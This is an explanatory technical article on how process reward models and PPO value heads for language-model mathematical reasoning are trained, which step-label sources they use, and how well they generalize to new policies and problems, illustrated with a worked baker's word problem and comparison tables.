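# How process reward models and value heads for language-model reasoning generalize beyond their training data

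## What process reward models and value heads are

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores each step of the reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. A value head estimates how much reward will follow from an unfinished piece of reasoning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the value head alongside the language model. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but that check doesn't show which steps helped or hurt. PRMs and value heads both address this difficulty. Developers use PRMs to choose among several solutions and to supply extra reward during training, and they use value heads to divide the credit for a success among the steps that led to it.

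A small problem will serve as the example throughout. A baker makes 12 trays of 15 rolls, sells 100 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 8. How many bags does she need? A language model might write:

1. The baker makes 12 × 15 rolls.
2. 12 × 15 = 180.
3. 180 − 100 = 80 rolls remain.
4. 80 ÷ 8 = 10, so she needs 10 bags.

These four steps form a reasoning chain. A prefix is the problem plus the first part of the chain, for example up to the end of step 2. The language model that writes the chain is called the policy, whether or not anyone is training it. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, which treats writing as a series of decisions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as an action, which adds that token to the text. The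 only missing element is the reward, which developers have to construct from data.

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, and its training labels come from the final answer alone. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early verifier for ranking whole solutions. They sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. For the baker's chain, an ORM returns one number, while a PRM returns four, one at the end of each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) writes the score of step t as a function of the problem and all steps up to t, with values from 0 to 1. Some newer PRMs are generative verifiers, which write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict.

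### Two quantities that both get called a step's value

A score for a reasoning step can measure whether the step is correct or how likely a particular policy is to succeed if it continues from that step. Correctness doesn't depend on the policy, since "12 × 15 = 180" is true no matter who writes the next line. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve the name PRM for a model that judges the current step and call one that predicts future success a value model. Much of the literature uses these terms less strictly.

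A step can be correct and still lower the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose that after step 2 the policy writes "the 100 sold rolls came from 100 ÷ 15 = 6⅔ trays". This is true, and a careful solver can still finish from there, because the remaining 5⅓ trays hold 80 rolls. But a small model that drops the fraction will count 6 remaining trays, then 90 rolls, and get the wrong answer of 12 bags.

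Conversely, a prefix can have a high success probability even though its last step is wrong. Suppose step 2 is "12 × 15 = 170". The policy then gets 70 rolls and 8.75 bags, recomputes the product because the division came out uneven, and reaches the right answer, 10. This is a recovery chain, meaning a chain that contains a wrong step, corrects it and reaches the right answer. If the policy recovers in seven out of eight continuations, the prefix has a success probability near 0.88.

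The gap between the two quantities is small on easy problems and large on hard ones. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics read model-written solutions that ended in the right answer. They found an error in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. Errors included missing justifications, so not all of these solutions are recovery chains. Still, a right answer to a hard problem is weak evidence that every step was sound.

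Success probability, unlike correctness, also depends on the policy. The same prefix might have a 0.75 chance of success with a small model and 0.99 with a strong one.

### Where the step labels come from

To train a PRM, developers need a label for every step, which they get from human annotators, sampled continuations or another language model.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label solution steps. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that one model built on GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 problems. Annotators marked a step as negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward. The tray step above would probably be labeled neutral. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions,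 which brings the score closer to measuring correctness alone. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses an older rule from Jonathan Uesato and colleagues that also accounts for promise, under which a step is an error if it is incorrect or if it puts the right solution out of reach until someone revises it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, dispensed with annotators by defining the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure that potential they used rollouts, completions that a language model samples from the prefix. Take the baker's chain up to the end of step 2, sample eight rollouts and check the eight final answers. If six say 10 bags, the Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value is

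6 ÷ 8 = 0.75,

and its standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.15.

A 95% interval by Wilson's method runs from about 0.41 to 0.93, so eight rollouts can distinguish a hopeless prefix from a safe one but little else. Halving the standard error would take four times as many rollouts, or 32 for this step. Wang and colleagues call the share of successes a soft label. Their hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the baker's prefix gets a 1. They used eight rollouts per step and trained their PRM on the hard labels. Mistakes and lucky guesses by the model that writes the rollouts affect these labels.

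The last way to get step labels is to have a strong language model read the solution and mark each step. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a 72-billion-parameter model on 860,000 solutions. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did it for subjects outside mathematics and included the reference answer in the labeling model's prompt. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), most step labels still come from human annotators or sampled continuations.

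Whatever the source, the usual training loss for a step with label y and score r is the cross-entropy

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)],

added up over the steps. On average this loss is smallest when r equals the mean label of similar steps, so the meaning of a score depends on the labels behind it. For a well-calibrated PRM, a 0.75 learned from human labels means that annotators would approve about three such steps in four. Learned from soft rollout labels, it means that the model which wrote the rollouts succeeds three times in four. Learned from hard ones, it means that in three such cases out of four at least one of the eight rollouts got there.

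### The value head and the advantage

In PPO, the policy generates a chain and a checker assigns it a reward, commonly 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then uses the value head, also called a critic or value network, to help determine which tokens to make more probable. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction: developers copy the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning, or a reward model if they have one, and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Zhang and colleagues built their PRMs in nearly the same way, and the differences are mainly in the labels and when the training happens.

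For a chain of T tokens the value head's loss is

(1/T) Σ ½ (V(prefix) − G)²,

where the sum runs over the chain's prefixes, V is the prediction, and G is the reward that the chain collected from that point on. When the only reward comes at the end, G is the same for every prefix in the chain. If the baker's chain ends in "10 bags", all its prefixes get the target 1, including any that contain a slip.

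A single outcome of 0 or 1 is weak evidence about a probability, but minimizing squared error over many outcomes moves the prediction toward their average. If the policy succeeds from some prefix with probability p, the expected loss of a prediction v is ½[p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v²]. Its slope is v − p, so the loss is lowest at v = p. In effect, the value head learns from soft rollout labels with one rollout per prefix. However, a long prefix rarely occurs twice in training, so the value head has to generalize even on the problems it trains on. It can only arrive at a prediction of 0.75, for example, by pooling the outcomes of prefixes that the network represents as similar.

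PPO turns these predictions into advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action from the same prefix:

A = r + V(next prefix) − V(prefix),

where r is the reward for the action itself, usually zero until the end. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, lowers that of actions with a negative one, and limits how far a single update can go. Strictly, each action is one token, but the arithmetic is the same for whole steps. Say the baker's prefix is worth 0.75 after step 2. If step 3 ("80 rolls remain") lifts the value to 0.95, its advantage is 0 + 0.95 − 0.75 = +0.20. If the policy had written the tray step instead and the value had dropped to 0.40, the advantage would have been −0.35. The last step collects the reward and nothing follows it, so its advantage is 1 + 0 − 0.95 = +0.05.

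An advantage is the difference between two estimates, so it contains the errors of both. With eight rollouts at each prefix, the +0.20 for step 3 would have a standard error of about 0.17. An advantage of 0.20 is also large for a step in a real chain. On a sample of competition problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the probability of success. The value heads they trained ranked alternative next steps little better than chance.

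Value heads also take a lot of computation. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the value model is commonly about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative, uses no value model and compares each solution's reward with the average reward of other solutions to the same problem.

A training run can use both a PRM and a value head. Wang and colleagues used their PRM's scores as rewards at the end of each step, so the reward r was no longer zero mid-chain. A value head in such a run learns to predict future PRM scores, so any flaw in the PRM becomes part of the value head's target.

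### From step scores to one answer

Choosing among whole solutions requires a single score for each one, and the rule that computes it from the step scores is called the aggregation. Zeng and colleagues consider the minimum step score, the last step score and the average. Wang and colleagues used the minimum, while Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct.

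Best-of-N samples N solutions, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one. Weighted majority voting groups the solutions by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total. Plain majority voting returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model, so it is the standard baseline.

Here are three sampled solutions to the baker's problem, with invented scores:

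| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Last | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the chain above | 10 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| B: has 12 × 15 = 170 | 9 | 0.98, 0.40, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| C: goes by way of 6⅔ trays | 10 | 0.95, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Best-of-3 correctly picks A under the minimum or the product, but picks B, which is wrong, under the last score or the average. B's later steps score well because each follows from the line before; 170 − 100 is 70, for example. Weighted majority voting returns the right answer, 10, under all four rules. With the minimum, the totals are 1.40 against 0.40. Voting is this reliable only when right answers are common in the sample. A good scorer matters more when they are rare, and Lightman and colleagues report that their PRM regularly picked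 out correct solutions to problems that the policy solved only a few times in a hundred.

The rule for combining step scores into a solution score may not matter much. Lightman and colleagues compared the product with the minimum, counting neutral steps as either correct or incorrect, and accuracy on 500 problems ranged from 77.4% to 78.2%, a difference of four problems. The product does penalize longer solutions, falling from 0.66 for four steps scored 0.9 each to 0.43 for eight.

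### The test sets, and the ways in which data can shift

Four test sets recur in the evidence:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems much like the baker's.
- MATH has 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems, by the count in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024), many of them at competition level. Many papers test on just 500 of them, which Lightman and colleagues held out after moving the other 4,500 test problems into PRM800K.
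- ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, and the task is to find the first wrong step or declare that there is none.
- MMLU-Pro has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories, among them law, history and physics.

To run a PRM on ProcessBench, researchers commonly treat the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does. The reported F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. A model that accepts every step gets 0% on flawed solutions, 100% on flawless ones and an F1 of zero.

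A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If a PRM was trained on chains like the baker's, the subject might change to contract law, or the difficulty might rise to olympiad level. The solutions might come from a stronger model that writes them differently. The chains might run to hundreds of steps, with false starts and corrections. The wording might change while the mathematics stays the same, as when "12 × 15 = 180" becomes "twelve fifteens make 180". For a value head, there is a further shift even if the problems stay the same, because the policy changes during training, which changes the success probability the head is supposed to predict. Most of the measurements come from open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters working on mathematics, so the evidence is thinner for other subjects and for the largest systems.

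Yang and colleagues write that learned scores "remain proxies for the intended objective". A proxy can be good enough to pick one solution out of eight and still fail once a policy trains against it for thousands of updates. Is a score of 0.95 still a good proxy for the correctness or success recorded in the training labels when the chain comes from an unfamiliar policy and addresses an unfamiliar kind of problem?

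## How training labels shape what a process reward model learns

A PRM can fit its training labels perfectly and still misjudge a new policy's steps, because some labels are correct only for the policy used to produce them. This can happen even when the subject, difficulty and wording stay the same, and it matters most for PRMs trained on rollouts.

### The same step under a weak and a strong policy

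Suppose a weak policy and a strong policy both complete the same prefixes of the baker's problem. The success rates p in this table are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them. A hard label from eight rollouts is 0 only if all eight fail, so its chance of being 1 is 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Prefix ends with | Last step correct? | Success rate, weak | Success rate, strong | Chance of hard label 1, weak | Chance of hard label 1, strong |
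|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | – | 0.35 | 0.95 | – | – |
| 12 × 15 = 180 | yes | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 100 ÷ 15 = 6⅔ trays | yes | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 12 × 15 = 170 | no | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

A PRM trained on the weak policy's soft labels should give the correct product a score of about 0.40, which is accurate for the weak policy but 0.58 too low for the strong one. Pooling the two sets of labels is worse, because the wrong product under the strong policy then gets a higher label (0.70) than the correct product under the weak policy (0.40).

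*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such labels misstate correctness. A wrong step gets a good label when the policy later corrects the error or guesses the right answer. A sound step gets a bad label when the policy goes wrong afterward. In the table, the strong policy's hard labels for "170" are good almost every time, while the weak policy's hard labels for the tray step are bad about two times in three. With a stronger policy for the rollouts, fewer sound steps get bad labels but more wrong steps get good ones.

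In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in real labels. They had four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters complete each ProcessBench solution eight times from each step, then compared the first step from which every completion failed with the first error marked by human experts. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems the model could rarely solve by itself. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

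Labels estimated from rollouts often disagree with human labels. Xie and colleagues used seven Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to produce hard labels for PRM800K's test steps, and these matched the human labels only 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. Larger models weren't much better. The 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 65.5%. When another language model read the rollouts and discounted any success that came from revising the step being labeled, agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%, so self-correction explains only part of the gap. Some of the rest probably comes from sound steps after which the policy failed to reach the right answer. These labeling errors are harder to fix because a failed rollout doesn't show whether the earlier step caused the failure.

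One remedy is to adjust for the policy's strength. For steps close to the predicted error, Ding and colleagues divide the success rate by the policy's success rate on the bare problem and cap the result at 1. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio and labels a step correct if the ratio exceeds 0.5. With the invented rates, the weak policy's label for the correct product rises from 0.40 to 1. But the strong policy's label for "170" becomes 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74, which is still above 0.5, because the ratio does little to correct for a policy's ability to repair mistakes.

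### Rollouts, a model judge and human annotators compared

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of label sources. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four datasets and tested each PRM in two ways. The first test was ProcessBench, whose two olympiad-level sets are OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The second was best-of-8 selection, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions to problems from seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

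| Label source | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy, % | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| 72-billion-parameter judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
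| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Models trained on the new rollout labels detect errors best on grade-school problems, but their performance drops steeply on harder ones. Performance declines far less at olympiad level with human labels, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems. This fits the account above, because a policy that writes a sound step on an easy problem usually goes on to solve it. Rollout success is therefore a close match for step correctness on easy problems, but the match weakens as problems get harder.

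Only the two middle rows use the same solutions. Between those two, training on the judge's labels gives a lead of 6.4 points on average and 20 points on OlympiadBench. The human-labeled data also has solutions from a different source, so some of its lead may come from the solutions rather than the annotators' labels. Judge labels also contain errors, which are a bigger concern in fields such as law and medicine.

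PRMs trained on the two rollout datasets also failed in opposite ways. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the new rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the flawless solutions, as one would expect if its training data marked many sound but difficult steps as bad. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 93.8% of the flawless solutions but found the error in only 7.4% of the flawed ones. It is therefore hard to predict whether a PRM will be too strict or too lenient from knowing only that it was trained on rollout labels.

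Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge's labels and the rollout labels agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a PRM trained on them was clearly better at finding errors than the one trained on all the rollout labels. It roughly matched the PRM trained on the judge's labels while using less than half as much data.

In a larger run, the same filter cut 3 million examples to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels performed much better afterward. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one successful rollout for a positive label, and results on both tests got worse as they required more. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they released, trained on filtered hard labels, reached an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8. A 72-billion-parameter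 version reached 78.3 and 69.3%.

The filter probably discards most recovery chains, because the judge marks the slip as an error while the rollouts mark it as correct. The released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on the remaining data, still located 53.9% of errors in solutions with correct final answers (averaged over the four ProcessBench sets), compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K and 3.8% for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. It apparently learned to recognize errors mainly from solutions where they led to a wrong answer, and this ability carried over to solutions where they didn't.

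### Why best-of-N can favor the wrong PRM

In best-of-8, the PRM trained on the new rollout labels ranks first and the one trained on human labels drops to third. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test, because best-of-N checks only the final answer and policies often reach a right answer through faulty steps. A PRM can lose points by correctly giving such solutions low scores, and it loses none by missing the faults. Developers who tune PRMs for best-of-N will then end up with something close to an ORM. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues report that four open PRMs gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If solutions are ranked by their minimum step score, the final step, which contains the answer, sets the score of those solutions.

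The mismatch between the test and the purpose is real, but the evidence for the drift is weaker. The best-of-8 results span only 1.6 points, and all four PRMs in the table score below plain majority voting, which reaches 66.2%. The low final scores also have a simpler explanation, since rollout labels alone could produce them without any tuning for best-of-N. Once a solution has stated a wrong answer, its probability of success is zero, so a PRM that had learned success probability perfectly would give that step its lowest score in every wrong solution.

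The label source also affects how step scores should be combined. Multiplying suits scores that measure each step's correctness, but success probabilities at successive steps are forecasts of the same event, and the last one already takes the whole chain into account. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum worked better with human or judge labels. Lightman and colleagues found that the product and the minimum perform similarly, but they used human labels, so their finding shouldn't be extended to PRMs trained on rollouts.

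### Success probability, first errors and rankings

Developers can train a PRM to predict the position of the first error instead of the chance of success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the label this way because the correctness of later steps becomes ambiguous once a chain has gone wrong. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the step scores, the probability that the first error is at step j is

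r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ).

Solution B from the previous section had scores of 0.98, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.97. The probability that its first error is at step 2 is 0.98 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59.

A third target is the ranking of steps by Q, the log-odds of success after each step. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, call their version the Process Q-value Model. They prove that, under an ideal policy, Q rises with each correct step and falls with each wrong one, with a wide gap between the two groups. Such a policy nearly always follows a correct step with another correct one and succeeds more often from correct prefixes than from wrong ones.

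The success probability at an early correct step is an average over good and bad continuations. A later correct step rules out some of the bad ones, so its value is higher. This proof treats all correct steps at a given position as interchangeable, so it doesn't cover the tray step, which is correct but lowers a weak policy's chances.

To train the model, Li and Li compute for each correct step t

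−log [ exp(Qₜ) ÷ ( Σ exp(Q of correct steps up to t) + Σ exp(Q of wrong steps + ζ) ) ]

and average over the correct steps. The first sum includes the bare problem, whose Q is fixed at 0. The loss is small only when Qₜ is well above the earlier correct steps and exceeds every wrong step by more than the margin ζ. Li and Li leave out the order among wrong steps because datasets commonly mark everything after the first error as wrong without checking. Adding that order to the loss mostly lowered accuracy.

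The comparison between the margin-based loss and ordinary cross-entropy used Math-Shepherd's labels for both. In the most favorable case, on 500 MATH problems with 128 solutions each from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, best-of-N accuracy was 39.8% with cross-entropy and 51.4% with the margin-based loss. With eight solutions per problem, the gain was 4.0 points. With 128 solutions from two smaller policies, it was 2.0 to 2.6 points at the better of two margins. The best margin also differed between policies, which is a drawback for a method meant to work on unfamiliar ones.

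In one of their examples, a seven-step solution makes a sign error at step 4. The cross-entropy PRM's score falls from 0.85 at step 3 to 0.63 at step 4 and drops below 0.5 only at step 6. The score from the Process Q-value Model, which is trained with the ranking loss, falls from 0.48 to 0.004 at the error. This model ranks the three earlier, correct steps above the error, but they also score below 0.5, so the usual ProcessBench threshold would flag step 1.

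The difference between ranking attempts and estimating their probability of success is larger in *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which tests a score for comparing unfinished attempts of equal length by coding agents. On one attempt at each of 500 software tasks, the average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the attempts and their eventual outcomes were the same at both steps. Read as a probability of success, the score had a cross-entropy of 0.755 at step 10 and 3.514 at step 100, both worse than the 0.69 from guessing 0.5 every time.

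Of these targets, the position of the first error should carry over best to another policy. The label stays true no matter which policy continues the chain, although the PRM may still fail to recognize an error in unfamiliar writing. A success probability should carry over worst, because the correct value changes with the policy. A ranking falls in between. In the invented table, the three steps rank in the same order for both policies, despite very different success rates. But rankings can also differ between policies. For example, a policy that checks its multiplication but makes mistakes with fractions would do better from "170" than from the tray step. And since the Process Q-value Model learned from rollout labels, it also learned their mistakes about which steps are correct.

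*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one model on two separate labels, one for correctness as judged by a language model and one for success probability as estimated from outcomes. This seems sensible because a developer can then see which of the two predictions has failed on new data.

### The case for rollout labels

Rollout labels need only problems with checkable answers and some computing time. Wang and colleagues obtained about 440,000 labeled solutions this way. On 500 MATH problems, with 256 solutions each from a 67-billion-parameter model, their PRM reached 47.0%, against 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. Sun and colleagues used binary search to find the first error instead of testing every step in turn, which cut the computation needed for labeling by 64%.

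Careful processing of rollout labels also closes much of the gap with human labels. Sun and colleagues trained a PRM on only 50,000 steps, with solutions and rollouts from Llama and Qwen models. In best-of-128 on policies from other families, it reached 38.0% with Gemma2-2B and 57.2% with Phi-3-mini, compared with 35.8% and 56.2% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. So rollout labels can be useful beyond the policies that generated them. Ding and colleagues used labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and matched the average F1 of a PRM trained on PRM800K on ProcessBench (56.8 against 56.5). But their PRM accepted only 45.4% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM800K one.

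Success probability is arguably the better target for search, because a search procedure has to choose which unfinished solution to continue. A PRM that gives the tray step a high score because it is true will lead a weak policy to continue a solution it can't finish correctly. Zhang and colleagues also consider value models particularly well suited to search.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that step rewards should serve the final answer even at the expense of step correctness, because a policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach a correct answer. They reward each step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the probability of success. Rewarding only the probability of success after a step can favor a step that lowers that probability by 0.05 from a promising prefix over one that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker prefix.

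Setlur and colleagues measure the advantage under a separate policy, which they call the prover. A very strong prover succeeds after good and bad steps alike, and a very weak one fails after both, so neither helps much to distinguish good steps from bad ones. In the invented table, the tray step lowers the strong policy's chance of success by 0.08 and the weak one's by 0.35. A useful prover can be weaker than the policy it helps to train. In experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, search with these rewards was more than 8% more accurate than reranking whole solutions with an ORM, and reinforcement learning was five to six times as sample-efficient. This kind of PRM is deliberately fitted to a particular policy, so a developer who moves to a much stronger or weaker policy would probably need a new prover and new rollouts.

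## How well PPO value heads rank partial solutions

A PPO value head learns from the policy it predicts, so it mostly avoids the policy mismatch that affects PRMs trained on rollouts. But it still has to generalize to new prefixes. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this by comparing value heads' predictions with the results of hundreds of rollouts from the same prefixes. As mentioned earlier, the value heads ranked next steps with near-chance accuracy. Their predictions were also often far off.

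### The comparison with 256 rollouts

Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned two open mathematics models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on the written solutions in MATH or GSM8K. They then trained each model with PPO on problems from the same dataset, going through the problems about eight times and sampling eight solutions per problem. Poor PPO settings would make value heads look worse than they need to, so the researchers first searched for settings that worked well and adopted implementation details recommended in earlier work.

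Next they split solutions into steps, at line breaks for GSM8K and at line breaks and punctuation for MATH. From the end of each step, they sampled 256 rollouts using the policy at that point in training. They used the share of rollouts that reached the right answer as the prefix's reference value. With 256 rollouts, the standard error of this estimate is at most 0.031.

They ran the same tests on VinePPO, their proposed replacement for standard PPO. During training, it replaces the value head's estimates with estimates from a small number of rollouts, nine per prefix by default, and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. If seven of nine rollouts succeed after step 2 of the baker's chain and eight of nine succeed after step 3, VinePPO gives every token in step 3 an advantage of 8/9 − 7/9 ≈ +0.11. These estimates are noisy but correct on average, even with one rollout per prefix.

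For the ranking test, the researchers sampled five new next steps from one prefix and checked whether the step with the highest estimate also had the highest reference value. The results for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH were as follows:

| Measurement | PPO value head | Nine rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 of the reference | Few at first, rising to about 65% | 70–90% throughout |
| Picking the best of five next steps (chance is 20%) | Near chance for much of training, slightly better later | High accuracy throughout |
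| Size of the error along the chain | Grows | Shrinks |
| Kind of error | Often high predictions for prefixes that nearly always fail, and the reverse | Random scatter, widest at a value of 0.5 and absent at 0 and 1 |

The 70–90% hit rate is possible only if the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails from most of the prefixes. Nine rollouts can only produce estimates that are multiples of 1/9, so for a prefix with a true value of 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, and both miss by more than 0.05. If the prefixes in the PPO run were similar, many of the value head's misses were on chains whose outcome was already nearly certain.

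Kazemnejad and colleagues compared predicted with reference values and measured the error along the chain for both models on both datasets. They report the ranking test, which gave their most striking result, only for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH.

### High explained variance without any ranking

The same value heads looked healthy on a common diagnostic called explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the reference values that the predictions account for:

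1 − Σ(v − v̂)² ÷ Σ(v − v̄)²,

where v is a prefix's reference value, v̂ is the prediction and v̄ is the average reference value. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that PPO's explained variance improved during training and describe the values as close to one.

An invented example shows how this can happen alongside near-random ranking. Suppose that values differ between problems with a standard deviation of 0.35, because the policy finds some problems much easier than others. Alternative next steps from the same prefix differ with a standard deviation of only 0.05. A predictor that returns each problem's average value and ignores the reasoning chain would capture

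0.35² ÷ (0.35² + 0.05²) = 0.1225 ÷ 0.125 = 98%

of the variance. It would also give all five candidate steps the same score and so pick the best one 20% of the time. A predictor that ranked the steps perfectly could gain at most two more points of explained variance. In real data, values also change along the chain, so the example doesn't reproduce the measured figures. It does show that a developer can't use explained variance to check whether a value head ranks next steps well.

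Some evidence suggests that PPO value heads move toward predicting similar values throughout a response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) argues, with experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, that the loss favors such predictions because every prefix of a response has the same training target. *Hista and Numca* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares value estimates with the results of many rollouts, and reports that the predictions of PPO value heads "regularly degenerate to a simplistic baseline".

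Some papers compute explained variance against actual outcomes, and their figures aren't comparable with those computed against reference values. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, report 0.446 and 0.564 for PPO value heads trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Their value heads weren't necessarily worse than those of Kazemnejad and colleagues. In the invented example, if the policy succeeds half the time overall, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and differences in value account for 0.125 of that. Perfect predictions would then score only 0.5, because the rest of the variance depends on which continuation the policy samples. The predictor that ignores the chain would score 0.49.

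### Are the next steps too similar to rank?

The value head might do badly on the ranking test because the partial solutions it ranks are often about equally likely to succeed. Most steps hardly change the chance of success. In one of Kazemnejad and colleagues' examples, the policy finds the vertex of a parabola in eight steps. Six have an estimated advantage of 0.0, and the two that complete the square have estimated advantages of 0.2 and 0.5.

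If five candidate steps are all routine algebra, their true values may lie within 0.02 of one another. Each reference value has a standard error of up to 0.031, so the difference between two has a standard error of up to 0.044. The step with the highest reference value would then be close to a random pick, and even a perfect value head would pick the same step only a little more than 20% of the time.

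The results for nine rollouts count against this explanation. Estimates from nine rollouts are far noisier than estimates from 256. If the true values of the candidate steps were spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, nine rollouts would order a pair of steps the same way as the reference only about 58% of the time. But nine rollouts picked the best step with high accuracy, so many sets of candidates probably contained larger differences, which the value head also failed to detect.

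Some differences are large. In another of the paper's examples, the problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The policy sets out to compute f(4) instead of finding the x for which f(x) = 4, and this step lowers the estimated chance of success by 0.6.

Part of the advantage of rollouts over the value head could be an artifact of how the test handled exact ties. If the policy always succeeds after any of the five candidate steps, every reference value is 1 and so is every nine-rollout estimate. A program that breaks ties by taking the first candidate would then always count the rollouts as correct, but it would count the value head, whose outputs are rarely identical, as correct only one time in five. Such sets are probably common, because many prefixes have values near 0 or 1.

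*TPPO* (Futing Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Math-Shepherd's) reports a later experiment that deals with ties directly. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with PPO and examined the value head at five points in training. At each point, the policy wrote eight solutions to each of 64 training problems. The researchers sampled 128 rollouts at nine places in every solution, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They checked whether the value head's prediction moved in the same direction as the rollout estimate between neighboring places.

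The value head got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, where chance is 50%. In one case, when the policy wrongly claimed that an equation's only solution was x = 0, the rollout estimate fell by 0.992 but the value head's prediction rose by 0.036.

Futing Wang and colleagues separately trained only the value head, keeping the policy fixed. It was right on 50.51% of all nonzero changes and on 51.19% of those larger than one standard error (95% interval 49.57% to 52.69%). One standard error is a lenient threshold, because about a third of unchanged values would exceed it through noise alone. But in the full PPO run, between 60% and 68% of the nonzero changes exceeded it, so many of them must have been real. Near-ties therefore can't explain why the value head's accuracy was so close to chance.

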